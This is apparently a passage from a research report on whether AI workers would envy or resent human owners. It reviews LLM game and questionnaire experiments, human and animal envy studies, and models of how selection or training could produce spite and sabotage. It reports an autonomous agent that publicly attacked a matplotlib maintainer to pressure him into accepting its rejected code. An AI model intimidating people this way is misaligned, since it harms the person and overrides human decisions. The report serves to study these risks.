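Option A gives both sides the most points but leaves the model with fewer than its rival. If the model switches to B, it loses 1 point and the rival loses 5, 6 or 8. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a model that put no weight on being ahead would switch if its α, the weight it puts on being behind, was above 0.5 in the first two tables or 0.25 in the third.

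In the constant-gap table, choosing C over B takes 3 points from both the model and its rival and leaves the model ahead by 2. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this choice, because the gap stays the same, so the choice is either spite or a mistake.

The printed tables do not match the researchers' description of them. The researchers say that in the increasing-gap table a model widens its lead by earning more points, so it has no conflict between points and rank. In fact, the model's points fall from 4 to −1 as its lead grows from 3 to 5. The researchers also say that in the decreasing-gap table a model must choose between points and lead, but option B gives more points and a larger lead than D, and more points than C with the same lead. The models' choices are therefore safer evidence than the researchers' inferences from comparing the tables.

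In the constant-gap table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn and justified it as good for both sides, though both sides would have earned more from A. Mistral Small also chose B reliably, and the researchers called it cooperative. They took the same choice by Claude and DeepSeek as a sign that ethical language can hide a competitive aim. All three models gave up 1 point and ended up ahead of a rival that would otherwise have beaten them.

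Llama 4 Maverick went further: in the increasing-gap table, it moved from moderate options to ones that imposed heavy losses on the rival but also reduced its own payoff. In another conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C after seeing an aggressive move by its rival, giving up 4 points. It could have had the same lead by choosing B and giving up only 1 point.

Some choices that look envious may come from confusion. DeepSeek once chose option D, which gave it −3 and the rival −4, and explained that this left the rival only one point ahead, when DeepSeek itself was one point ahead. One of the researchers' scores is also confusing. The "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, so where the researchers report growing self-interest, the models were sacrificing more.

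The researchers also gave the models versions of four psychological questionnaires, on general envy, envy in particular areas, envy at work and sibling rivalry. On the questionnaire about particular areas, the models rated their envy of better-performing rivals between 4.73 and 6.73 out of 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" that GPT-5-mini was more intelligent. But the statements the models rated were already emotional (one was that a rival's success with users "eats me up inside"), and the prompts asked the models to reflect on the statements before answering. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that models may describe emotional states they do not have.

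On the workplace questionnaire, the models' answers ran against the human pattern. For statements that treat a colleague's success as a challenge to improve, the correlation between which statements went together in the models' answers and which went together in people's averaged −0.80. This is hard to reconcile with models simply copying human envy, though a questionnaire built for Spanish workers might not measure the same thing in software. The sibling questionnaire mainly showed models rating themselves favorably, with most describing themselves as more supportive and less likely to start fights than an imagined sibling.

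The models' self-reported envy poorly predicted their choices. GPT-5-mini reported the most envy of better-performing rivals, but in the game it adjusted its choices to balance its own points against its lead. Llama 4 Maverick reported only moderate envy but was the most destructive player. This evidence is weak because it covers only eight models, but it suggests that an owner who asked workers how envious they felt could easily suspect the wrong ones.

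### AI models in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game comes closer to measuring how much a player will give up over a grievance, because a responder who refuses an unfair split loses its own share. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, play both roles 100 times in each set-up. The sums ranged from 2 to 10 units, and offers were whole numbers.

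The claim that the model accepts any positive offer conflicts with its estimated α of 0.454. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with that α refuses anything below about 24% of the total, so it would turn down 1 or 2 units out of 10.

The whole-number offers may explain the conflict. One unit is half of a sum of 2 but a tenth of a sum of 10. A responder that accepts 1 unit out of 3 could have an α as high as 1, while one that accepts 1 unit out of 10 can have an α of at most 0.125. If the researchers treated the smallest possible offer as the model's minimum, they could get a fairly high α from a model that had never refused an offer. They don't show how they calculated α from the minimum, so the accepted offers are better evidence. That evidence is slightly mixed, because the average minimum rose to about 1.5 units when they gave the responder a male or female name, so the model must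 have refused some of the smallest offers.

Gemma offered more as a proposer than it demanded as a responder. In the versions with named players, its offers averaged between 46% and 48%. Corazzini and colleagues conclude that it is more averse to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. A worker with these preferences would share its own gains and accept almost anything in return, which would suit an owner well.

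Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to change such behaviour by inducing emotions. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Without an induced emotion, it mostly chose the option with the highest expected payoff in gambles with known odds. They induced emotions either by prompting the model with a character or story that expressed the emotion, or by adding a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to its internal calculations as it ran.

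As a responder, the model refused more unfair offers when the researchers steered it towards sadness or disgust, as people had in earlier experiments. The two methods seemed to work differently. After an emotional prompt, the model reasoned calmly about what a person in that state would do, then did it, a pattern the researchers summarise as "because I feel X, I choose Y". This looks very much like a model acting out what people have written about emotions, possibly including psychologists' work on sadness and the ultimatum game.

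Models can exaggerate the emotion in a prompt. In a related test, a prompt expressing mild fear made Qwen3 refuse every gamble, whereas frightened people only become more cautious. If grievance worked the same way, an AI worker playing a resentful employee might refuse offers that nearly any resentful human would accept. Adding the emotion to the model's internal calculations produced more human-like changes, but they were smaller and less reliable. Sadness and disgust are different emotions from envy, and the researchers did not test how models react to another player's wealth apart from the offer itself.

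Training for helpfulness may counteract any grievance a model inherits from human writing. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 to price the same object as a buyer and as a seller, its selling prices were lower than its buying prices, whereas people usually ask more for something once they own it. The researchers suggest that developers have trained models to be so helpful that the models default to fair prices and neglect their own interest. A developer who wanted a tough negotiator might have to undo some of this training, which could also bring back the grievance.

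Judging by Niszczota and Antoniou's survey, customers would probably not object if an AI worker refused unfair offers. Respondents were stricter about machines that treated others unfairly, and judged a low offer less acceptable from a machine than from a human when the recipient could not refuse it.

### Complaints that cost nothing

None of these models gave up anything it needed. An agent loses nothing by calling for radical restructuring in a survey. The points and money in the games were imaginary, so Qwen3 had nothing to lose, whereas a human who refuses a day's wages in an ultimatum game goes home without the money.

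A harder test would give each agent a fixed amount of computing time to finish a task and tell it that an idle owner receives 43 times what it earns. The agent could use some of that time to reduce the owner's income, at the risk of failing the task. A second group of agents would have the same option, but with an owner who earned no more than they did. If the first group used more of its time this way, the income gap would be the cause. Running both versions after easy work and after repeated rejections would show whether a grievance about work turns into spite towards owners.

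Hall told Gilson that his lab still wanted to connect attitudes to behaviour. He gave the example of an agent that summarises the news every day, and wondered whether its summaries would change if it became more Marxist. The question is useful even if the agent gives up nothing by changing its summaries, since a worker whose grievance slightly slants its output could harm an owner without losing its job.

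Outside the laboratory, at least one agent has acted against a person rather than only answering a survey, in a case that Anthropic (2026) describes as a warning sign. An autonomous agent running on software called OpenClaw submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Like the agents in the overwork experiment, it had just had its work rejected. It gave up almost nothing by attacking and had a practical aim, so the attack was closer to intimidation than to spite. The agent targeted the maintainer because of the rejection, and the maintainer's wealth played no part.

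## Whom would AI workers envy?

An AI agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer who had just rejected its code. Human envy also tends to have a nearby target, since people compare themselves with a colleague or a neighbour more often than with a billionaire. If AI workers did the same, they would mostly envy other AI workers, and might hardly care about an owner who receives 43 times their pay.

### Why people envy those near them

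Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that people envy those who are close to them in time, place, age and reputation, and he quoted a saying about potters who envy other potters. He thought nobody competes with the dead or with people who live at the far end of the world. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general. Hume thought a very large gap weakens or ends the comparison.

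The psychologist Leon Festinger's 1954 theory of social comparison holds that people want to know how good their abilities are, and compare themselves with others when they have no objective measure. They choose people near their own level, just as a beginner at chess learns little from losing to a champion and much more from playing another beginner. An AI worker may need such comparisons less, because it can often read its own error rate and earnings directly.

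Hill and Buss (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Envy*, argue that envy helped human ancestors compete for food, mates and rank. A person who felt bad on falling behind a rival, and so tried harder or undermined the rival, would have obtained more of these than a person who felt nothing. On this account, envy alerts people to advantages that matter in such competition. Hill and Buss expect a man to envy a rival who earns more, but not one who bakes a better soufflé, unless baking affects his income.

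They also explain that the nearest rival matters most because trying to beat that rival gives a person a stopping point, which trying to do one's best does not. An AI worker's nearest competitor would be another line of copies that does the same job, since that line could take its customers and its hardware. An owner who does no work doesn't compete for customers or jobs.

Other psychologists had suggested that envious people feel hostile because they think the other person's advantage is unfair. Hill and Buss expect hostility even when the advantage is deserved, because disparaging a rival helps a person compete. In their example, a man who loses a promotion hides his envy and mentions that the winner is the boss's nephew. So a complaint that an owner's wealth is undeserved could come from envy as easily as from a sense of justice, and it is hard to tell which from the words alone.

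Envy may lead people to submit, work harder or destroy what the other person has, and Hill and Buss argue that the response depends on the circumstances. A man in an average American city who envies his neighbour's house can earn the money for a better one. In a poor village where nobody can get the materials to build one, he may do better by damaging his neighbour's. An AI worker at subsistence resembles the villager because it cannot save to buy property. This account implies that if it envied an owner at all, its envy would be malicious.

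The account is still more a source of predictions than a tested theory. Hill and Buss acknowledge that little research on envy had taken an evolutionary approach. The account also concerns animals that competed for mates and food over many generations, so we can use it to infer which kind of envy would serve an AI worker, but not which kind its training would produce.

### What happened when workers learned what others earned

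Several economists have tested whom workers compare themselves with by revealing other people's pay. In *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about a newspaper website that listed the salaries of the state's public employees. A few days later they surveyed all staff there. Among those who answered, the email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to nearly half.

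Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, satisfaction with pay and work fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share who were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or a fifth. People above the median felt no better. Only about 28% of recipients visited the site because of the email, so the effect on those who visited may have been over three times as large. But only about a fifth of the staff answered the survey, and they may have cared more about pay than the rest.

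At one campus the researchers also asked new users of the site what they had looked up. Of these, 87% had checked colleagues in their own department, and only about a quarter had checked colleagues at other campuses or the university's best-known employees. Card and colleagues emailed some of the other staff there about a different website, which listed only the pay of top administrators. Among the 503 recipients whose survey answers they analysed, low earners did not become significantly less satisfied or more likely to look for another job. This is the closest the study comes to testing how workers react to hearing about a distant rich person. These low earners may have been indifferent, or they may already have known that administrators earned a lot.

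Learning about managers' pay can even encourage people. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, surveyed 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia. They asked each person to estimate the average pay of managers and of colleagues in the same position, then gave a random half accurate information. They followed the employees' hours through the swipes of their door cards, and also counted emails and sales:

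| Change in belief | Hours worked | Emails sent | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers earn 10% more than the employee had thought | +1.5% | +1.3% | +1.1% (could be chance) |
| Colleagues earn 10% more than the employee had thought | −9.4% | −4.3% | −7.3% |

Managers usually earned about two to seven times as much as the employee, while colleagues' average pay was usually within 16% of the employee's. Yet employees who discovered that their colleagues earned more became less satisfied and less tolerant of unequal pay, while learning what managers earned had no such effect.

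Ambition seems to explain the difference. When Cullen and Perez-Truglia told employees that managers earned more than they had thought, the employees raised their forecasts of their own future pay, but only if the manager's post was a few promotions away. Learning about pay in posts they could not hope to reach had almost no effect on their work. Cullen and Perez-Truglia caution that higher pay at the top may not motivate people who have little chance of promotion, such as Lyft drivers. An AI worker has no chance of becoming a human heir, so, based on the bank's results, hearing about one should neither encourage it nor slow its work.

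If an AI worker at subsistence followed the peer result and did 9.4% less work whenever its rivals earned 10% more, it would soon be unable to pay for its hardware. Competition would therefore select most strongly against envy between AI workers. Envy of owners might survive because it would seldom affect the work. But if the same disposition produced both kinds of envy, removing envy of other workers would also remove envy of owners.

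### When higher pay seems justified

In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) tested whether workers mind a pay gap less when they can see the reason for it. In a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India, they randomly chose whether members of a production unit all received the same daily wage or different wages based on their productivity at the start.

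When workers could not easily observe one another's productivity, unequal pay lowered output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points, even though workers on a daily wage presumably lost money by staying away. Unequal pay also made them worse at cooperating when cooperation would have benefited them all, which counts against the idea that grievance always helps workers unite. When workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, the inequality had no discernible effect on output, attendance or cooperation.

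A buyer could settle most pay disputes between two lines of AI workers by publishing their error rates. Such figures could not justify an idle owner's income, since everyone can see that the owner produces nothing. If the Indian workers objected to higher pay that nobody had visibly earned, an owner's income ought to provoke them more than any colleague's. But everyone in the experiment worked in the same unit, so it shows only how a reason for higher pay affects reactions to a colleague, and people may react differently to a stranger.

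### How the comparison group changes the size of envy

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion makes it possible to see how much depends on the choice of comparison. In a larger group, the formula averages a person's disadvantage over everyone else in the group. Take an AI worker that earns 1 unit, minds being behind with a weight α of 2, and lives in the economy of 1,000 workers and 10 owners, where each owner is about 42 units ahead:

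| Whom the worker compares itself with | Average gap | Loss of satisfaction (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other workers | 0 | 0 |
| All 999 other workers and all 10 owners | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Nine workers and the one owner they all serve | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Only the owners | 42 | 84 |

The worker's pay gives it 1 unit of satisfaction. If it compares itself with the whole economy, it is still slightly better off than if everybody had nothing. If the same worker, with the same pay and character, belongs to a household staff of ten and counts the owner as one of the group, it would prefer the whole household to lose its income.

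Card and colleagues found that a person's pay rank in their department predicted dissatisfaction better than the size of the pay gap. If AI workers cared only about rank, they would not care whether owners received four times their pay or 43 times. The workers would all be tied, a few places below ten humans.

### Wealth that nobody earned

These studies revealed only the pay of people with jobs, so their results may not apply to owners who do not work. People seem to react differently to advantages they consider undeserved.

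The psychologists Niels van de Ven, Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters separated benign from malicious envy in experiments that began in the Netherlands, because Dutch has a word for each. In a 2012 study, they varied how much another person deserved an advantage and how much control people had over getting it for themselves. Both factors changed the kind of envy people felt, but not its strength. Undeserved advantages produced more malicious envy, while benign envy was most common when the advantage was deserved and within reach. For an AI worker, inherited property is undeserved and out of reach, so envy of it would be more likely to be malicious, which agrees with Hill and Buss's village.

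But the study doesn't contradict Hume's observation that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general. If undeservedness changes the kind of envy without making it stronger, a worker that never compared itself with owners would have no envy that their inheritance could make malicious.

Resentment might not require people to compare themselves with the person they resent. In a 2002 study, Norman Feather and Rebecca Sherman asked students about a fellow student who had received high marks, deservedly or not, and then failed. Resentment of the earlier success, rather than envy of it, predicted whether they took pleasure in the failure. A worker could in principle object to an unearned fortune without wanting it or feeling inferior because of it.

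In an experiment by the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001), people gave up money to act on envy or resentment. Participants built up sums by betting, and some also received an arbitrary bonus. Each could then give up some of their own money to destroy other people's, and most did. Richer participants lost more, and many of those who destroyed money, especially the disadvantaged, appeared to care whether the target had deserved it. Still, participants had little else to do at that stage, which may have encouraged some of them to destroy money. They had also started as equals in the same room, so the targets were undeserving and nearby.

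People also object to unearned differences between strangers. Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden (2020) had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide money between two workers. Both groups accepted much more inequality when it came from differences in productivity than when it came from luck. The participants had none of their own money at stake, so their choices show what they thought was fair but not what they would give up for it.

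A lottery win is as unearned as an inheritance. Card and colleagues cite a study of the Dutch postcode lottery, by Peter Kuhn and others, which found that people were no less happy when their neighbours won. So an unearned fortune does not always distress the people who live near it. Perhaps people object less to luck when everyone with a ticket had the same chance, but AI workers would have had no chance of receiving a share of human property when it was distributed.

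### Whether an idle owner is a free rider

A free rider benefits from other people's work without doing a share. Experiments have repeatedly found that people will pay to punish free riders, including ones they are unlikely to meet again. If AI workers reacted the same way to an owner who lives on their work, they might want to punish the owner even if they did not see the owner as a rival.

*Punitive sentiment as an anti-free rider psychological device* (Price, Cosmides and Tooby, 2002) compared two explanations for anger at free riders. If the anger serves to recruit more people to a joint effort, those who stand to gain most from the effort should be the angriest. If it serves to stop free riders from getting ahead of those who did the work, a person's anger should depend on their own willingness to contribute. The results favoured the second explanation and suggested that a separate desire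 to reward people serves to recruit them. On this reading, the hardest-working AI workers would have the most reason to be angry at a free rider.

Price and colleagues propose that the mind counts someone as a free rider only if the person benefits from the joint effort, could have helped by making a sacrifice in proportion to that benefit, and did not make an adequate effort. They expect people to exempt anyone who takes no benefit or cannot contribute, for example because of injury. Delton and four colleagues (2012) examined the concept further with a memory test. Participants learn what members of a group did, then try to recall who did what. They tend to mix up people they have put in the same mental category, so their mistakes reveal the categories. According to the abstract in Cognition and Culture's *The Psychosemantics of Free Riding*, failing to contribute is not enough to make someone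 a free rider, because the intention to exploit others also matters.

Idle owners clearly benefit from the AI workers' efforts, but it is less clear that they could help by working. If the 10 owners in the example economy took jobs and were as productive as AI workers, total income would rise by about 10 units, or 0.7%. Pay would fall just below the running cost until about ten AI workers had shut down, so the workers would be worse off than if the owners had stayed idle. If humans were less productive than machines, they would contribute even less. By Price and colleagues' definition, a human who can no longer do useful work is closer to an injured member of the band than to a shirker.

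An owner could still contribute money. Each could give up half of an income of 43 and remain far richer than any worker, so workers would have better reason to be angry at owners for refusing to share than for refusing to work. Owners might answer that they already contribute the land and machines, without which the workers could produce nothing. The economist Joan Robinson rejected this kind of argument in 1942, saying that capital may be productive but owning it is not a productive activity. An AI worker would have read both views, and whether it saw owners as free riders would depend on which it held.

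Who counts as a free rider may also change with power. Price and colleagues suspect that groups of fairly equal members excuse people who would lose more than they gain by helping, but that powerful members come to see such people as free riders too. AI workers that gained bargaining power over humans might therefore become less willing to excuse them on these grounds.

### What humans and AI workers would both want

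In Hill and Buss's account, envy depends on competition for the same resources. Owners and AI workers would compete for some resources, such as electricity and land. Owners might also want computing hardware for their own entertainment or medical care, and each chip they used could have run a worker instead.

At subsistence, even a small rise in prices can stop some AI workers from running. Suppose electricity makes up a fifth of an AI worker's running cost, and owners use so much of it for heated pools and private flights that its price rises by 10%. The running cost then rises by 2%, from 1 unit to 1.02. In the example economy, pay can reach 1.02 only if the number of workers falls from 1,000 to about 936, so about 64 workers stop running because of how ten owners spend their money. Human workers don't usually die because the idle rich push up prices, so in this respect owners would be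 closer rivals to AI workers than the idle rich usually are to human ones.

Much of what owners enjoy would hardly affect the workers, though, since an AI worker has no use for a good dinner or an old painting. Owners who spent their money on such things and used only modest amounts of electricity would compete less with the workers. A rival line of copies, by contrast, would compete for the same hardware and power that a worker needs.

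### What the workers could see

The bank employees underestimated their managers' pay by 14% on average, and Cullen and Perez-Truglia found that those who learned the true figure did not tell even their closest colleagues. Human workers can thus stay unaware of large pay gaps for years. AI workers would have better access to the facts, because if they did all the work, some of them would keep the owners' accounts and book their holidays. They could also leave notes about what they learned for later copies of themselves.

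An owner could limit this by splitting up the work, so that one copy adds up a column of figures without knowing whose they are. This would make the work less efficient, and the owner would probably have to cover the loss, because workers on subsistence pay could not.

Knowing that a rich person exists may not be enough to make anyone envious or resentful. Cosmides and Tooby (2006), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, argue that human intuitions about fairness and punishment evolved in bands of a few dozen people and respond to cues from that world. An owner who shouts at the staff gives many more such cues than one who is only a name in a share register. Language models learned about owners from text, so a single sentence in their instructions might be enough of a cue. But in the overwork experiment, agents told that a human-operated system had received more credits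 showed no big change in attitude.

### Whether a human would look comparable

An AI worker and an idle owner lack nearly all the similarities that usually lead people to compare themselves with each other. They don't do the same job or need the same things to survive. The income that runs the worker for a day might not feed a person. Festinger's theory suggests that the worker would compare itself with other copies, and Hume would have thought the gap too wide for envy.

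A trained model learned to describe itself from human writing, which gives it a weaker reason to see humans as its equals. When it reads that "people" should share in what they produce, it may or may not count itself as one of them. Developers can influence this by how they train a model to talk about itself. A model that consistently regarded itself as a different kind of thing would have less reason to ask why it lived worse than humans did.

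Envy would be hardest to avoid among brain emulations, or ems. An em would remember growing up as a human, and the person whose brain was copied might still be alive and living on income from property. The two would share a childhood, a temperament and every skill they had on the day of the scan, but the human would receive 43 times as much as the em without working. Aristotle observed that people envy those who are like them, and these two would be more alike than any ordinary rivals. Owners who worried about this could use copies of people who had since died, or of people who had given their property away before the scan.

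## What does competition reward: output, rank or group success?

This report has mostly assumed so far that selection removes envy, because an envious worker produces less than a calm one. That holds when the number of copies a worker gets depends on its own output. But a developer may keep only the best worker from each small batch, and a firm may keep or drop whole teams. These methods favour different conduct, so knowing that AI workers would compete isn't enough to predict whether they would be envious.

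### Selection on a worker's own output

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) points out that this equation rules out spite, because the strategies that last are those that maximise a player's own payoff.

Suppose 1,000 AI workers each produce 10 units a day. One of them gives up half a unit of its own output to slip errors into a colleague's work, which lowers the colleague's output by 3 units. The saboteur now produces 9.5 units, while the other 999 workers average 9.997. If buyers pay each worker for what it delivers, the saboteur's lineage shrinks. The victim's shrinks faster, but the lineages of the remaining 998 workers grow relative to both.

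### Selection on rank within a small pool

Now suppose a developer tests the same workers in batches and copies those that beat the average of the others in their batch. The result depends on the size of the batch:

| Workers in the batch | Saboteur's output | Average of the others | Saboteur's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 7.0 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 9.0 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 9.84 | −0.34 |
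| 1,000 | 9.5 | 9.997 | −0.50 |

Sabotage benefits the saboteur if the damage, divided among the $N-1$ others, is larger than the saboteur's own loss. Here that means $3/(N-1) > 0.5$, which is true in batches of six or fewer.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that in a finite population, a player with such a strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and does so more strongly in smaller populations.

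Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, reached the same condition by way of genes, in a chapter that he and Stuart West also published as a journal article. He started from Hamilton's rule, which holds that selection favours an act if $RB > C$. $C$ is the cost to the actor, $B$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $R$ is their relatedness. Relatedness in this sense depends on whether the recipient shares more or fewer of the actor's genes than the average competitor does, so it can be negative. An individual's average relatedness to its whole pool, itself included, must be zero. It is related to itself by 1 and makes up $1/N$ of the pool, so

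$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}R = 0, \quad \text{which gives} \quad R = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

Sabotage that takes 3 units from the victim has a $B$ of −3, so $RB$ is $3/(N-1)$, and the rule gives the same limit as the table. W. D. Hamilton thought spite could matter only in tiny populations headed for extinction. Gardner argued that $N$ should count an individual's competitors, so spite can also spread in a huge population if each member competes with only a few neighbours.

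AI workers would come in families of identical copies, which makes sabotage more rewarding as long as a copy can recognise its own family and spare it. Gardner and his colleagues analysed a similar case, in which bacteria release poisons that kill other strains but not their own clones. If clones make up a share $k$ of a group, and a share $a$ of their competition takes place inside the group, their relatedness to the other members is

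$$R = -\frac{ak}{1-ak}$$

If a family of copies does 30% of the jobs at one firm and competes only with other workers there, $a$ is 1 and $R$ is −0.43. Selection would then favour a copy that gave up as much as 0.43 units to destroy 1 unit of a rival's output. If half of the competition is with workers elsewhere, the limit falls to 0.18 units. If the family competes equally with workers everywhere, $R$ is zero and selection never favours sabotage.

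Gardner expected spite to be most common when kin make up an intermediate share of a group, because a small family gains little by harming the others and a family that fills the group has no outsiders to harm. *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* (Inglis, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this in a bacterium that infects people. Spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global, and better at intermediate relatedness than at high relatedness. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of a few hundred people, so a firm could divide its jobs among three or four large families. Such a firm would meet Gardner's conditions if the families competed mainly with one another for its hardware.

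### Why rank selection would leave owners alone

Selection on rank changes what a responder should accept in an ultimatum game if both players belong to the same pool. Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder accepts $s$. The proposer gets $10-s$, so the other $N-1$ members of the pool gain $(10-s)/(N-1)$ each on average. Accepting improves the responder's position relative to that average only if $s$ is more than $10/N$. The responder should therefore refuse anything below 5 in a pool of two and anything below 1 in a pool of ten, but accept almost any offer in a pool of 1,000.

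*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) reports a model in which selection in a small population produces players who turn down money to punish the player offering it. It also cites evidence, which it calls weak, that young children tend to go for the highest payoff even in games designed to favour beating the other player, while older children can tell which kind of game they are in. An AI worker might similarly learn to be spiteful only when its rank counts.

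This reasoning applies only if the proposer is a competitor. No developer compares an owner's output with a worker's, or replaces the owner with copies of whoever scored higher. A worker that refuses 1 unit from an owner drops in rank, because it loses the unit while its rivals' scores stay the same. A worker that spends a tenth of a unit to destroy five units of an owner's income drops in rank for the same reason. Selection on rank could therefore fill an economy with workers that sabotage one another but leave the ten owners alone, unless the disposition spread beyond its original targets. A worker that had learned to dislike anyone ahead of it might also dislike owners, even though they are not in its pool.

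A saboteur also needs enough income to keep running. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gives an example with four players in two separate games. A newcomer with an aggressive strategy loses 1 and its opponent loses 10, while the two players in the other game gain 2 each. The other three players average −2, so the newcomer does better than average and its strategy spreads by imitation. Ireland doubted that profitable players would copy a bankrupt one, and he proposed a stricter test that counts only newcomers that at least break even. An AI worker earning exactly subsistence would fail this test if it sacrificed any income.

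Selection on rank would have the most effect where someone else pays for the hardware, as developers do during training. But ranking alone doesn't reward spite. When a developer shows a rater two answers and rewards the better one, neither answer can damage the other. Spite could help only where agents act on one another, for example by playing against each other or sharing files and computing time. A worker that became spiteful in such a setting would still be spiteful when it entered the market, where selection on output would begin to remove the trait.

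### Selection on a team's output

A hen that pecks her cage mates may lay more eggs than they do, so a breeder who picks the best layer from each cage can end up breeding bullies. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, chose between families instead. Starting in 1982, Muir housed hens that shared a father together in one cage, then kept or rejected each family as a group. Over four generations, the yearly figures changed a great deal:

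| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Average survival doubled, while the laying rate rose by less than a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens staying alive. Most of the improvement in survival occurred by the third generation. In the sixth generation, the hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%), which suggests that hens had been dying mainly because of one another. Muir concluded that breeders might no longer need to trim the hens' beaks.

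Muir kept the unselected hens in single cages, so the table compares the selected line only with its own ancestors, and changes in care over the years could explain some of the improvement. After seven generations, Craig and Muir (1996) made a fairer comparison in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* by putting different stocks into 12-hen cages at the same time. The selected hens fought and threatened one another less than the unselected stock they descended from. Hens of a commercial strain fought and threatened one another more than either.

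A firm could choose between teams of AI workers in the same way. A worker might raise its own output from 10 to 11 by taking computing time from nine teammates, whose output falls from 10 to 9.5 each. A firm that copied its most productive individuals would copy that worker. But the team's total output has fallen from 100 to 96.5, so a firm that kept only its best teams would drop the whole team. Breeding by group works through relatedness, because in a cage of sisters the genes for bullying mostly harm other carriers of the same genes. In a team made up entirely of one worker's copies, all the harm falls on the same line, so bullying can't help that line get ahead.

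How teams treat owners would depend on what the score measures. If a firm counts the work a team delivers, a team on strike scores zero, so resentful teams disappear, as do quarrelsome ones. If teams keep their earnings and pay for their own copies, a team's score is its income, part of which comes from bargaining with owners. A shared grievance could then help a team grow, but only if it made the members hold out together and if no other team would do the work for less.

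### Whether farm animals had any envy to lose

Muir's hens are weaker evidence than they seem for Caplan's comparison of ems with farm animals bred for docility, because a hen can peck a cage mate without caring how much food the cage mate gets. Breeding can remove a dislike of unequal shares only from animals that have one, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether animals do.

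The argument began with a 2003 experiment on capuchin monkeys by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, described in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*. Two monkeys in neighbouring cages swapped tokens for food. They kept trading when both received cucumber, but when one received a grape for the same token, the other often refused to trade or rejected its cucumber.

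Friederike Range and colleagues later asked pairs of dogs to give a paw in turn. According to *A Shared Food Source Is Not Necessary to Elicit Inequity Aversion*, dogs that received nothing stopped giving their paw when their partner was getting food, but kept giving it when they were alone. They didn't mind if the partner's food was merely better. In 2017, Jennifer Essler and colleagues tested wolves and dogs raised under the same conditions, and both species gave up sooner when only their partner received food. *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion* compared dog breeds developed for close cooperation and breeds that work independently, and found that both objected to unequal treatment.

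Other researchers doubt that any of this shows a sense of fairness. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review, points out that an animal's refusal in these tests usually doesn't change how much food its partner gets, so refusing widens the gap, whereas in an ultimatum game it closes the gap. *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* explores another possible explanation, that a dog stops because seeing its partner eat makes food seem available, but it then gets none.

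In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had chimpanzees play a version of the ultimatum game used with people. One chimpanzee chose between two ways to divide ten raisins, and another could accept or refuse. If it refused, neither got any. Responders took nearly every offer that gave them anything, even 2 raisins out of 10 when the proposer could have chosen an equal split. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from tests in which animals could accept or reject a reward, and found no sign that they objected to receiving less than others.

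If Ritov and colleagues are right, farm animals never had the disposition that owners would want to breed out of AI workers, so their docility doesn't show whether that disposition can be bred out. If dogs do object to unequal treatment, they share the objection with wolves, and thousands of years of breeding for life with humans did not remove it. Either way, the comparison does little to support Caplan, though it does support the narrower claim that choosing the right breeding stock can quickly reduce fighting.

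### How machine learning might select for spite

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce an AI that wants to harm others:

- **Commitment.** Spite can pay by making threats believable, as in bargaining. They think this is likeliest in games where one player's extra aggression makes aggression less worthwhile for the other, as in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The two firms that chose how much to produce in the earlier example were in a game of this kind.
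- **Rank.** If only the highest scorer in a group of agents survives, an agent can win by lowering the others' scores, and a wish to do so becomes a shortcut to reward.
- **Imitation.** If the people who demonstrate a task retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, a model that learns to copy them may pick up a wish for revenge.
- **Faulty generalisation.** A model may learn something harmless or useful in training and apply it too widely. Humans may have done this with revenge, since people in economic games punish partners whom they will never meet again, when they have nothing to gain from deterring them.

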